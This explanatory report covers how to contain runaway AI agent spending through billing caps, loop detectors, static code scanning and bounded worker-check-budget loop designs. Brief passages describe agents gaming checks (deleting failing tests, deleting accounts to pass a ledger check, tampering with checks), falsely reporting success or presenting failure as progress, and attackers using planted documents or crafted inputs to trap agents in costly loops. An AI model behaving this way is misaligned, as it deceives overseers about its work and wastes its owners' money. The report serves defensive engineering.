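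According to Google's *Billing*, customers can cap spending on each project that uses Gemini models, but the billing data can be about ten minutes old, and long tasks such as agent sessions may go over the cap. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says customers are responsible for what they spend during the delay. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported that charges had risen by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would add $100.

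Google also caps each billing account's monthly spending at $250 on the lowest paid tier, $2,000 on the next and $20,000 or more on the highest. New customers get the lowest cap by default. Google automatically moves them to a higher tier as they spend more, so the protection weakens for the customers whose agents do the most.

Cloud companies apply similar caps to some other services. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes monthly caps, each for one service in one project. Google Cloud tracks spending against them using estimated costs at list prices, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. IT Brief UK reports that Google intends the caps to take effect within minutes for AI services. Once a cap applies, Google Cloud blocks new requests but finishes those already in progress, and bills the customer for any excess. Storage and servers that are already running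 still cost money. If an administrator lifts a cap by hand, it stays off for the rest of the month unless the administrator also raises the amount.

A payment wallet is funded in advance, and payments stop when it is empty. Khan gives the example of ATXP, a service that returns the error "Payment Required" once an agent's wallet runs out, although a request already in progress can still exceed the balance. A prepaid account with a model provider works similarly. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, Google stops every key on the account, though delays can push the balance below zero. Google recommends automatic refills to avoid these interruptions, but automatic refills are why prepaid balances failed to cap spending for Albergotti and Jenkins. Customers can, however, limit the total refills in a month.

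The main examples compare as follows.

| Place | Example | What it covers | At the limit | What can go over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Docker Agent | One session | Stops the run | The current turn |
| Gateway | LiteLLM, as Khan tested it | One key | Refuses the next call | The current call |
| Provider | OpenAI alert | A project or organisation, by month | Sends a notice | Everything |
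| Provider | OpenAI hard limit | A project or organisation, by month | Refuses calls | Spending during a short delay |
| Provider | Google's Gemini cap | A project, by month | Blocks calls | About ten minutes of spending, or more in long tasks |
| Cloud billing | Google Cloud cap | One service in one project, by month | Blocks new calls | Calls in progress and spending during the delay |
| Wallet | ATXP | A prepaid balance | Refuses requests | Calls in progress |

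### One cap for the run and another for the account

Most spending limits outside the agent's own code are monthly. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap cannot stop a runaway agent because it acts on a total that is known only after the run has finished.

This is too strong for the hard limits that providers now offer, which can block calls in the middle of a run. With a monthly limit of $1,000 and billing data ten minutes old, the accounting agent would have reached the limit after 72 seconds and spent another $8,300 before the calls stopped. The total loss would have been about $9,300 instead of $50,000.

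Microsoft is right, however, that a monthly cap is too high to limit a single run, because it has to cover everything the account does in a month. If a company makes 2,000 runs a month at an average of $2 each and sets its cap at $5,000, a runaway agent can spend the entire $5,000 on the first day. The cap then blocks all the company's other agents until somebody raises it or the month ends. A cap of $10 per run would have stopped the runaway agent at $10 and let the others keep running.

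Caps on single runs aren't enough either, because spending adds up across runs. At $10 a run, the same company has now authorised up to $20,000 a month. If a faulty schedule starts a new run every minute and each spends its full $10, the company loses $14,400 a day although no run exceeds its cap. Only a limit on the account would stop that. The two caps serve different purposes, so the run cap should be tight and take effect before each call, while the account cap can be looser and take effect slightly late.

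TokenOps caps what a run may spend. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the agent to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt and tells the agent to answer with what it has. If the next call might exceed the budget, it limits the output or refuses the call. At the cap, it halts the run and refuses all further calls until an operator resumes it. Microsoft prefers to try the milder measures first because halting a legitimate run also does harm.

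In Microsoft's test of 27 runs, average spending per run was $0.068 without controls and $0.014 with them, a reduction of 79%. The number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The test was small, was run by the system's own developer, and measured whether runs finished cheaply, not whether their answers were right. A cheaper model told to wrap up will nearly always cost less. The test also combined the cap with several other rules, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from the cap.

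The right size for a run's cap depends on how much the costs of useful runs vary. If nearly all of them cost between $1 and $3, a cap of $5 catches a runaway run early and rarely stops a useful one. If one useful run in 20 costs $40, the operator has to choose between stopping that run and letting any other run waste up to $40. If the $40 run hits a cap at $39 and the operator has to start it again from the beginning, the final bill is nearly $80. Docker Agent doesn't offer to continue when a budget runs out, because it treats the budget as a ceiling that the developer set deliberately. Raising the budget requires editing the configuration.

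## Detecting loops while the agent runs

A loop detector is code that watches a run for repetition or lack of progress and raises an alarm. The main weakness of a spending cap is that it has to be high enough for the longest useful run, so it lets every runaway agent spend just as much. A loop detector can make up for this by catching the problem earlier. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens per turn, at the uncached price used earlier, and gets stuck after turn 20, when it has spent $1.68. A $10 cap ends the run after 49 turns. A detector that raises the alarm after four useless turns would let the operator end it at $2.40.

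Loop detection saves more money when the cap is higher. In the earlier example with an occasional $40 run, the operator can set the cap just above $40 and rely on the detector to catch most stuck runs much earlier. A good detector also wouldn't flag the $40 run, because it responds to repetition rather than spending.

In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a user reported that Google's model would sometimes call a tool successfully and then keep calling it for hours, in some cases for 37 hours. On one day, 83 calls to the model cost more than £400. When the user ran the same prompt again a few minutes later, it finished within seconds. This is one user's account, but it shows why a loop detector must do more than count errors, since every one of those tool calls had succeeded.

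A runtime detector can act only after a loop has started, whereas the source-code search by Hou and colleagues can work before then. But the detector can also catch an agent that gets stuck even though its code is sound.

### Matching repeated steps

The simplest detectors look for exact repetition. A typical one works like this:

1. After each turn, the program puts the tool call into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments don't matter.
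2. It joins the call to its result and computes a hash of the two. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same text and almost always different for different texts.
3. It adds the hash to a list of the most recent steps.
4. It raises an alarm if one hash appears in the list too many times.

*DeLoop* (2026), a paper that uses repeated actions to train agents, gives a formal version. If *a*ₜ is the tool call at step *t*, *o*ₜ its result and κ the conversion to a standard form, the step's signature is

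*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ),

and the step is a repeat if the same signature occurred earlier in the run. In one example, an agent has to count clusters of servers on a grid, with one tool that finds an unvisited server and another that marks it as visited. The agent searched three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. The second and third searches added nothing.

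If the signature leaves out the result, a detector can flag normal work as a loop. For example, an agent might read a queue of messages by repeating the same "next message" call and getting a new result each time. AG2's *LoopDetector*, part of a framework for building agents, compares only the tool's name and arguments, so it would issue a warning at the third call. *DeLoop*'s definition includes the result, so these calls would not count as repeats.

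Including the result in the signature still doesn't distinguish an agent that is waiting from one that is stuck. An agent that checks on a long computation every minute may receive the word "running" 30 times, which produces 30 identical signatures. If the result also includes the elapsed time, no two signatures match, but then a stuck agent can go undetected for the same reason.

A rule that counts identical steps in a row also misses an agent that alternates between two actions, such as making an edit and undoing it. To find a cycle of *p* steps, the program has to check whether each step matches the one *p* steps earlier (*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋ₚ) for several steps in a row. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, checks for patterns of two to four steps, so it would miss a cycle of five different steps. It treats clicks at nearly the same spot as the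 same action, since an agent rarely clicks exactly the same pixel twice.

Another method is to count repeats within a window, whatever their order. *loop_detection.go*, a file from the coding agent Crush, raises an alarm if any signature appears more than five times in the last ten steps. This can catch a loop even if an occasional different step interrupts it. But an agent that alternates strictly between two steps produces each signature exactly five times in ten, so it never triggers the alarm. The agent described in *Tool Loop Detection* uses clock time instead. It blocks identical calls that come too close together, so it misses slow loops.

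*TIDE* (2026) compares an agent's states rather than its actions. A cycle is a path that brings the agent back to an earlier state, and it becomes a loop only when the agent immediately repeats it. An agent that walks into a dead end and back has made a cycle but not a loop. The paper measures the share of all actions spent in loops. Comparing states works well in a puzzle, where the program has the exact position of every piece. In ordinary software work, the state includes files, servers and other people's changes, so it is hard to determine whether the agent has returned to an earlier state.

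Repetition is only moderately good evidence that a run will fail. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated from the third time an agent took the same action in the same state. On 134 simulated household tasks, 44 runs contained a repeated step, and 14 of those still succeeded. On two other sets of 100 tasks each, 3 of 64 and 7 of 51 runs with a repeated step succeeded. Stopping every run at its first repeated step would have ended 135 failing runs early, but it would also have stopped 24 runs that went on to succeed, or 15% of the runs stopped.

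### The rules in current agents

The coding agent OpenHands has a detector that is on by default and can halt the run. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, it looks for five patterns in everything since the user's last message:

- the same action with the same result, four or more times
- the same action ending in an error, three or more times
- three or more messages in a row from the agent, with no user input or meaningful progress
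- two action-result pairs that alternate for six or more cycles
- repeated errors about a full context window

The detector flags errors after fewer repeats than other results, presumably because repeating a failed command is rarely useful. Two actions match only if the agent's accompanying "thought" is also the same, so an agent that repeats a command but explains it differently each time may go undetected. In the official demonstration, the user tells the agent to list the same folder five times, and the detector flags the agent as stuck after the fourth. This is arguably a false alarm, since the agent is following its instructions.

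OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, allows more repetition. Its *Tool-loop detection* describes a history of 30 calls, a warning after ten repeats and a block after 20. The program warns about identical calls whatever they return but blocks them only if the results are also identical. It has a separate rule for known waiting commands. When it compares the results of shell commands, it ignores details such as duration and process number. Ignoring them prevents a changing number from hiding a loop, but it also makes legitimate waiting look more repetitive. An agent that checked a 40-minute job every minute could reach the blocking threshold halfway through.

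This detector is off by default because OpenClaw's developers find that the best models rarely need it, but they recommend it for smaller models. A second guard is on unless the user explicitly disables detection. After the program compacts an overfull history, this guard ends the run if the agent makes the same call three times with exactly the same result. It is meant for compaction loops like the two Claude Code cases in Khan's catalogue.

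The table shows how much these thresholds matter for the earlier agent, which has spent $1.68 when it starts repeating the same call and getting the same result.

| Rule | Identical steps needed | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| AG2, warning | 3 | $2.21 |
| OpenHands | 4 | $2.40 |
| Crush | 6 | $2.81 |
| OpenClaw, warning | 10 | $3.72 |
| OpenClaw, block | 20 | $6.56 |
| $10 cap, no detector | – | $9.80 |

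Even the slowest rule saves about a third of the money. Waiting for six repeats instead of three costs only 60 cents more, so an operator worried about false alarms can reasonably wait a little longer.

Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, also has a loop detector. The detector is on by default, and the number of turns in a session is unlimited, according to the Gemini CLI settings page. The detector combines three checks (Google, 2025). The first counts repeated tool calls. The second splits the model's text into pieces of equal length, hashes them, and raises an alarm when the same piece recurs often enough and its occurrences are, on average, no more than five pieces apart. The third periodically asks a model whether the conversation is going in circles.

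The text check does not run inside blocks of code, because code is naturally repetitive. Other repetitive text can also trigger a false alarm. In the forum thread *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported asking for a network address in binary, only for the editor to cut off the answer in the middle of a long run of zeros. The support team confirmed that the answer was valid and the alarm apparently false. Exempting such text would prevent the mistake, but the check would miss any loop within it.

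According to a comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another agent's code, Gemini CLI tells the model to take a step back when it first detects a loop, and ends the run only at the second detection. Claude Code and Codex, according to the same comment, have no loop detection and rely on the model instead. These are another developer's descriptions and may be out of date.

Blocking the repeated call isn't always enough to end a loop. OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection* warns that if a developer sets a threshold for blocking but none for stopping, a model can keep requesting the blocked call forever.

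### When the wording changes

Exact matching fails as soon as the agent rephrases. A program can instead convert each query or message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the lists. The usual measure for two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The program might raise an alarm when five successive queries all have a similarity above 0.9. This could catch an agent that searches for "cost of runaway AI agents" and then for "how much do runaway AI agents cost". It could also flag an agent that looks up a company's sales for 2021, 2022 and 2023, where the queries are almost the same but each answer is new. And it would miss an agent that drifts aimlessly from one subject to another.

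Research on reasoning models suggests that meaning often starts to repeat before wording does. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences in a model's reasoning into 200 groups by the model's internal activity. Before an exact loop began, the sentences still differed in wording but kept falling into the same few groups. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe a model that kept deriving the same fact about a word puzzle in different ways, then repeated one statement until the end.

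Pipis and colleagues attribute such loops to imperfect learning. Suppose the training examples take the right next step with probability 1 − *p* and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability *p*. If the model can't tell the right step from *n* − 1 others that look equally plausible, it splits the 1 − *p* evenly among all *n*, and each gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the right step gets 0.14 and the easy step 0.3. A model that always chooses the most likely step will restate the fact, which leaves it in much the same position, so it will restate the fact again. More randomness reduces the looping but doesn't correct the probabilities, so the model still takes longer than necessary.

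In tests on problems from a mathematics contest, a small model with randomness turned off looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Larger models generally looped less, which fits OpenClaw's advice to use detection with smaller ones. If agents behave similarly, loops will be most common on hard tasks. Useful runs also take longest on those tasks, so a false alarm there wastes the most work.

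Duan, Pang and colleagues tried to predict loops before the text began to repeat. A classifier gives each sentence a score *x*ᵢ, which is higher when the model's internal state resembles a loop. Their program then keeps a running total,

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*),

where *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. If *r* is 0.2 and four sentences score 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the total goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.8 and 1.6. Isolated high scores soon fade, but a series of them adds up. The program raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

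Across eight models, this method predicted 64% to 76% of the loops, but it also raised an alarm in 24% to 34% of the cases without a loop. The warning came about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition started. At $20 per million output tokens, 1,500 tokens cost 3 cents, so a detector that waits for exact repetition loses very little in these cases and avoids many of the false alarms. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial provider don't normally have.

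An early warning could be worth more in an agent, where each turn may cost dollars. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that work through a command line. They measured the entropy of the agent's choice of action, which is high when several actions are about equally likely and near zero when one is almost certain. Two equally likely options give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.08. Entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agent started repeating itself. Their program raises an alarm if recent entropy values consistently differ from those in runs that didn't loop.

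When the program responded to this warning by making the model's choices more random, loops became less common, but most remained. The share of runs that looped fell from 26.7% to 22.9% for one model and from 13.7% to 8.2% for another. Entropy also drops when an agent is rightly confident, such as when it applies the same correct change to 50 files.

Duan, Pang and colleagues note that an attacker could also exhaust a service's computing resources by deliberately sending inputs that trigger loops.

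### Measuring progress and asking a second model

A detector can measure what the agent's actions achieve rather than the actions themselves. For a coding agent, it might count failing tests. For an agent that operates a screen, it can check whether the screen has changed. zeptoclaw's *Stuck detection*, from the code of a small personal assistant, hashes the screen and counts three unchanged screens in a row as a sign that the agent is stuck.

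Measuring progress handles some cases that matching gets wrong. An agent that tries 20 different commands without fixing a single test is making no measurable progress, even though it never repeats itself. But a measure can change without progress. A clock in the corner of the screen makes every screenshot different, and an agent can reduce the number of failing tests by deleting them. Some useful work also leaves the measure unchanged for a long time. An agent that spends 15 turns reading unfamiliar code before making the right edit would look stuck until it made that edit.

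When no simple metric is enough, a second model can read the transcript and judge whether the agent is making progress, as Gemini CLI's periodic check does. It may recognise that two agents are stuck asking each other for clarification, even if they word the request differently each time. It can also take the task into account and avoid flagging an agent that is supposed to wait for a download.

The judge costs money too. If it uses the same model at the uncached price and reads the whole history after every tenth turn of a 100-turn run, it reads 1.1 million tokens in total, for $4.40. That is about a tenth of what the run itself costs without caching ($40.40), but more than the run costs with full caching ($2.98). Reading only the last 20 turns each time lowers the judge's cost to $1.52, but the judge may then miss that the agent tried the same approach 50 turns ago. A cheaper model reduces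 the cost further but is probably a worse judge. An agent that describes each failure as progress can also mislead any judge that relies on the transcript.

*CANDID* first checks for loops with a deliberately oversensitive pattern rule. When the rule reports a possible loop, a model is used to decide whether the program should intervene. This keeps the number of model calls low, but the model never checks anything the rule misses.

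### Research loops

A program can detect a research loop by counting what each search adds. Suppose an agent's first nine searches find the following numbers of sources it hasn't seen before.

| Search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sources | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for the last five | – | – | – | – | 22 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

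Every query is different, so exact matching finds no repetition. An alarm set to go off when five successive searches yield fewer than three new sources goes off at the ninth search. By then the agent has 23 sources, 22 of them from the first five searches.

If each search adds 25,000 tokens and nothing is cached, the run has cost $4.50 at that point, compared with the $82 calculated earlier for 40 turns of that size.

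Now suppose that the tenth search would have found the one document that answers the question. The rule has stopped the agent one step too early. The operator has saved the $1 that search would have cost but lost the answer, on which the agent had already spent $4.50. The numbers before the tenth search are the same whether or not it succeeds, so no rule based on them alone can distinguish the two cases.

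A wider window makes this mistake less likely but costs more when the agent really is stuck. If the rule covers ten searches instead of five and the agent finds nothing further, the alarm comes at the fourteenth search, after the run has cost $10.50. If the tenth search contains the answer, the wider window lets the agent reach it.

The right choice depends on what the answer is worth. An additional search is worthwhile if

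*q* × *V* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that it finds the answer, *V* the value of the answer and *c* the cost of the search. With an answer worth $50 and a search that costs $1, the agent should continue as long as the chance is above 2%. For an answer worth $2, the chance would have to be above 50%. The same row of zeros can therefore justify stopping one task and continuing another. The difficulty is that nobody knows *q*, and the number of new sources is only a rough guide to it.

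The rule works poorly when new sources add no new information. A search for the $47,000 conversation described earlier would keep producing new pages, almost all of which retell one team's account. An agent could collect them for hours without triggering the rule. The same happens when an agent drifts off the subject and keeps finding new but irrelevant pages. A program can merge copies of the same text, but paraphrases are harder for it to recognise.

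The opposite error is to treat useful work as a loop because it turns up no new sources. If the task is to check whether anyone has published a study on a question, five well-chosen searches with no results are good evidence that nobody has. An agent that rechecks a figure in its existing sources also finds nothing new, but it may be improving the answer.

A better measure would be the number of questions the agent has settled. The program could have the agent list at the start what it needs to find out, then have a second model check after every few searches which items now have a sourced answer. In the example, if the first five searches had settled four of five questions and the next four had settled none, the operator would at least know what the agent was still looking for. This would catch an agent that collects irrelevant pages, but it depends on the second model's accuracy and on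 a good initial list, which can become outdated because the questions change during some research.

### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if runaway agents are rare. Suppose that 1% of runs are runaways, and that the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the healthy runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are runaways, and the detector catches 90. Of the 9,900 healthy runs, it flags 495. The share of alarms that are right is

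90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common runaways are. The table shows this for a detector that catches 90% of runaways.

| Healthy runs wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right, if 1% of runs are runaways | If 10% are runaways |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 67% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |

For this reason, accuracy figures from a test don't carry over to ordinary use. Duan, Pang and colleagues evaluated their method on test sets in which half of the cases looped. With one model, it predicted 76% of the loops and wrongly flagged 28% of the other cases, so about 73% of its alarms were right. If only 1% of cases looped, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be right.

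Exact matching does better. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested a detector that flags any sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times at the end of a model's output. People checked 81 outputs without knowing the detector's results. By their judgment, it had found 82% of the loops, and 88% of its alarms were correct. But the researchers picked the outputs from several categories rather than at random, and they tested model text, not agents' actions. Comparable figures for agents in everyday use are hard to find, and the 1% in the example is an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate.

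Long runs make false alarms more likely, because the program usually checks after every turn. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a healthy run of ten turns has about a 1% chance of being flagged, and one of 100 turns has

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The long, useful runs that detection is meant to spare are therefore the ones it is most likely to interrupt.

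A second check, like the one in *CANDID*, can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a judge confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones. Of the 585 alarms, 81 correct and about 50 false ones remain, so 62% of the remaining alarms are correct. This optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A run that looks repetitive to a program may look repetitive to a model too.

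With the original detector, stopping every flagged run could cost more than it saves. If each runaway caught saves $8 and each healthy run stopped costs $2 to repeat, then over 10,000 runs the detector would save $720 by catching 90 runaways and lose $990 by stopping 495 healthy runs. Sending the agent a message instead of stopping the run could cost less. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates the analysis of genetic data, a message telling the agent to summarise its work ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases. At 5 cents each, messages after all 585 alarms would cost about $29.

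## Bounding the loop before the agent starts

Spending caps and loop detectors act after the agent has already spent some money, and a detector sometimes stops a run that should have continued. The owner can also make sure before the run starts that every loop must end, and work out the longest the run could take.

Suppose an agent may make five attempts at a task, each starting with an empty history and lasting at most ten turns. At 2,000 tokens per turn and the uncached price used earlier, input costs up to $0.44 per attempt and $2.20 for the whole run. An owner who finds this too much can change the design before spending anything. These limits work at any speed, and nobody has to watch the run or judge its progress. The accounting agent made more than four calls per second, so a limit of 20 calls would have ended its loop within five seconds.

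### When an exit is not a limit

Nearly every agent loop has an exit, including the web search loop in bisheng, described earlier. Each model response includes a finish reason, a label for why the model stopped writing. The program calls the model again if this label is missing or is "tool_calls", meaning the model has requested a tool. Any other label ends the loop.

In ordinary use, the model probably searches a few times and then answers, so a test would find nothing wrong. But the exit depends entirely on the model's output. If the model requested another search every time, the loop would never end, because the code has no timeout or limit on the number of rounds. Hou and colleagues therefore don't count this exit as a limit. They add that an outsider could exploit such a loop, for example with a document that leads the model to keep requesting tools.

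The code also has a "break" command, but it ends only the inner loop that goes through the requested tools. Judging by the code, if the model's first request is for anything other than a web search, the inner loop ends before the program adds anything to the history. The outer loop then sends the model the same prompt again.

An effective bound covers the whole repeated path, so the loop must end whatever the model or its tools return. A developer can check for one by assuming the least helpful response at every step and seeing whether the loop still ends. In bisheng, a counter that ended the outer loop after 20 rounds would pass this test.

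A limit on an inner loop doesn't bound the whole run unless the outer loop has a limit too. Suppose one agent writes each version of a report in at most ten turns, and a second agent sends it back until it is good enough. The number of versions is unlimited, so the number of turns is too. If the developer also allows at most five versions, the writing takes no more than 50 turns. Limits on nested loops multiply, so if each of those turns can start a sub-agent with a ten-turn limit, the sub-agents can add another 500 turns.

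Most agent frameworks offer a turn limit or a similar setting. Hou and colleagues list such settings in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. They found that developers sometimes leave these limits out, set them so that they have no effect, or apply them to a part of the program that isn't the loop.

### Searching code for missing limits

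To find such faults, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that analyses Python code without running it. It works in four stages:

1. It extracts the parts of the code that matter for a loop: repeated sections and retries, calls to models and tools, additions to the history or other stored data, exits, and limits.
2. It connects these parts in a graph, with arrows from each part to whatever can run next.
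3. It looks for cycles, which are groups of parts where the arrows lead from any one to any other.
4. For each cycle that includes costly calls or growing data, it determines what decides whether the cycle continues, and whether a limit covers all of it.

In bisheng, each pass of the outer loop calls the model and adds to the history. IAL-Scan records that whether the loop continues depends on the model's output, and that no limit covers the loop.

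Many agent loops are harder to find because the code contains no loop command. In LangGraph, for example, a developer declares that the model step leads to the tool step and back, and the framework repeats the steps. IAL-Scan has rules for translating such declarations in eight frameworks. In a test without these rules, it raised 276 alerts instead of 74, and only 61 of them were real faults.

The search covered 6,549 public projects and found 340 suspicious cycles in 264 of them. A language model, which could dismiss cases but not add them, reduced these to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers read the code behind each alert and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The other six loops had an effective limit that IAL-Scan missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

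Endless retries, unlimited tool calls and conversations without a turn limit account for 47 of the 68 faults. Of the other 21, nine are workflows whose steps lead back to one another and seven are programs in which messages keep re-entering the agent. The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 faults could run up costs and that 19 could fill the context window.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but this isn't an estimate of how common the fault is. The sample contains only public Python projects that use one of the eight frameworks, so it is weak evidence about companies' private code. IAL-Scan also missed at least seven faults, which the researchers found by checking alerts from two other methods. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found something suspicious, and nobody checked the other 6,285 for missed faults. The filter is unreliable too.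 In two repeat runs, it kept 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed faults.

The true number of missing limits in these projects is therefore probably higher. Even that number wouldn't include agents that have sound code but make no progress, such as one that has a turn limit but is stuck in a research loop.

OpenAI's Codex, one of the two other methods, had three minutes to search each of the 264 projects. It found 50 of the 68 faults but raised 140 alerts, and it ran out of time or failed in 75 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, because the 68 faults are the ones it had found itself. Still, a developer without a specialised tool could apparently find many missing limits by asking a coding agent to look for them.

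### A worker, a check and a budget

Even when every loop has a limit, the owner may not know how much work the limits allow in total, which is hard to calculate if the model chooses each step as it goes. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) proposes fixing the plan in advance. The plan is a graph of steps with no path back to an earlier step. It can't change while the agent is carrying it out, although the program can replace it with a new version. Wei proves that such a run ends but leaves the experiments to future work.

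*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) extends this idea and provides working software. Each step in its design has a worker (usually an agent), a check and a budget. The check is a separate program, such as a set of tests, that the worker can't alter. It examines the files the worker produced and ignores the worker's description of them. The budget is the maximum number of attempts, each consisting of one run of the worker followed by one run of the check.

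If the result passes the check, the step is done. If it fails, the worker tries again until the attempts run out. If the check can't return a pass or fail, for example because its reference file is missing, the step ends with an error, since the worker can't fix that. The program also ends the run if the worker has tampered with the check.

Unlike in an ordinary agent loop, the worker cannot end the run by claiming to have finished. This prevents an agent from passing off bad work as complete, but without a budget, a check that nothing can satisfy would keep the worker running forever. In one experiment, a configuration mistake caused a coding agent to report success without changing the files it was supposed to repair. The check rejected the result four times, and the run stopped at its four-attempt limit.

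A single step with a budget of *m* attempts ends after at most *m*, provided that each attempt ends, because a counter goes up by one with each attempt and nothing lowers it. The software can also stop a step early when several attempts in a row have changed nothing. With a budget of ten attempts and a window of three such attempts, a worker that gets stuck after two useful attempts stops after five. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested four cases of this kind with a simple scripted worker, and the number of attempts matched the prediction each time.

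### Why repairs need their own budget

A plan with five steps in a row and three attempts per step takes at most 15 attempts if the program never returns to an earlier step. But if the second step collects figures and the fifth keeps failing to write a summary because a figure is missing, more attempts at the summary won't help. The program has to send the work back to the second step, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call a repair.

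A repair reruns the chosen step and every step that depends on it. It also restores their attempts, because a step that had used up its budget couldn't otherwise run again. The limit of 15 therefore no longer holds. The summary step can fail three times, trigger a repair, get three new attempts and repeat the cycle, so the plan can run for ever even though the step never exceeds its budget of three.

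Bhardwaj and colleagues use one repair budget, *R*, for the whole plan, and nothing restores it, because a limit on repairs per step would not bound the loop if a repair also restored that limit. Their software rejects any plan that allows repairs without a plan-wide budget.

To prove that the plan now ends, they track two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. The example starts at (2, 15) if *R* is 2. Each attempt lowers the second number by one. A repair may raise the second number again, to 15 at most, but it always lowers the first, and nothing raises the first. There can thus be only two repairs, and only a limited number of attempts before, between and after them. If step *i* has a budget of *m*ᵢ attempts and there are *n* steps, then

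total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ).

For five steps of three attempts and *R* = 2, this gives

(2 + 1) × (5 × 3) = 45.

The owner can calculate this from the plan's settings before the agent starts. Each repair allowed can add up to 15 attempts.

The repair budget doesn't have to be global. The paper warns that two steps with separate repair budgets could keep repairing each other forever, but this can happen only if repairs restore those budgets. Otherwise, the total number of repairs can't exceed the sum of the budgets. A single number for the whole plan is still easier to read and harder to get wrong.

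The formula gives a deliberately loose upper bound because it assumes that every repair reruns all the steps. If the only possible repair in the example goes from the fifth step back to the fourth, each repair adds at most six attempts, and the true maximum is 15 + 2 × 6 = 27. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the looser figure because an owner can calculate it without tracing which steps depend on which.

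### Limits that nothing enforced

A calculated maximum holds only if the software enforces the limits used to calculate it. Bhardwaj and colleagues audited their own system and counted six limits that it declared but didn't enforce.

The clearest case is a time limit. All 69 of their sample tasks specified one, and the software displayed it before each run. But the software checked it against the elapsed time only between attempts, so it couldn't interrupt an attempt in progress. In a task with a 120-second limit, one attempt ran for more than 300 seconds before an unrelated default setting ended it.

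When the researchers fixed this, they found that most of the limits were far too low. Sixty-five of the 69 tasks allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, but a real agent typically needed about 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed because the limit didn't work and the test worker finished each attempt in 0.4 seconds.

The rule for stopping a stuck worker had failed too. After each attempt, the software compared the files with a copy from the start of the run. Once any attempt had changed a file, every later attempt seemed to have changed something too, so the rule could never stop the worker. The successful tests of this rule were run after the repair.

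Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend that, for each limit, developers delete the code that enforces it and see whether a test fails. If none does, the limit may have no effect. This check might have exposed the fault in Microsoft's TokenOps, which passed every test even though two agents could together spend twice their cap.

The checks need testing as well, because a check that accepts bad work ends the loop too early. The researchers deliberately damaged finished files, counted how often the checks still accepted them, and found 47 faults. For example, one check on a set of accounts required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could have passed by deleting the accounts.

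After the researchers repaired these faults, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged files. But they had used the same tests to guide the repairs, so this result showed only that those tests could find no more faults. They then left the checks unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that removed a file's content but kept its structure, leaving, for example, a contract with all its headings and no text beneath them. The checks accepted 14 of these 60 files, or 23.3%.

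The figure of 23.3% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 35%. It also applies to files that the researchers damaged deliberately, so it doesn't show how often these checks would accept an agent's bad work in ordinary use. It does suggest a cost of larger budgets. If every bad result had an independent 23.3% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three would get through is

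1 − (1 − 0.233)³ ≈ 55%.

These checks give the same verdict on the same file every time, so the attempts wouldn't really be independent. But a worker that keeps submitting different bad results gets more chances to find a gap in the check.

### How much a proved bound is worth

The study by Hou and colleagues and *Bounded Loops* are both preprints, published before peer review. This matters little for the proof about repairs, which is short enough for a reader to check, but the measurements need more caution. Hou and colleagues confirmed the 68 faults by reading the code, and they don't report running any of the loops or getting confirmation from the projects' developers. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the sample tasks and checks themselves, and the lead author founded the company that develops the software, though they disclose this and have published the code. The faults they report in their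 own system are more convincing than its good results, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults.

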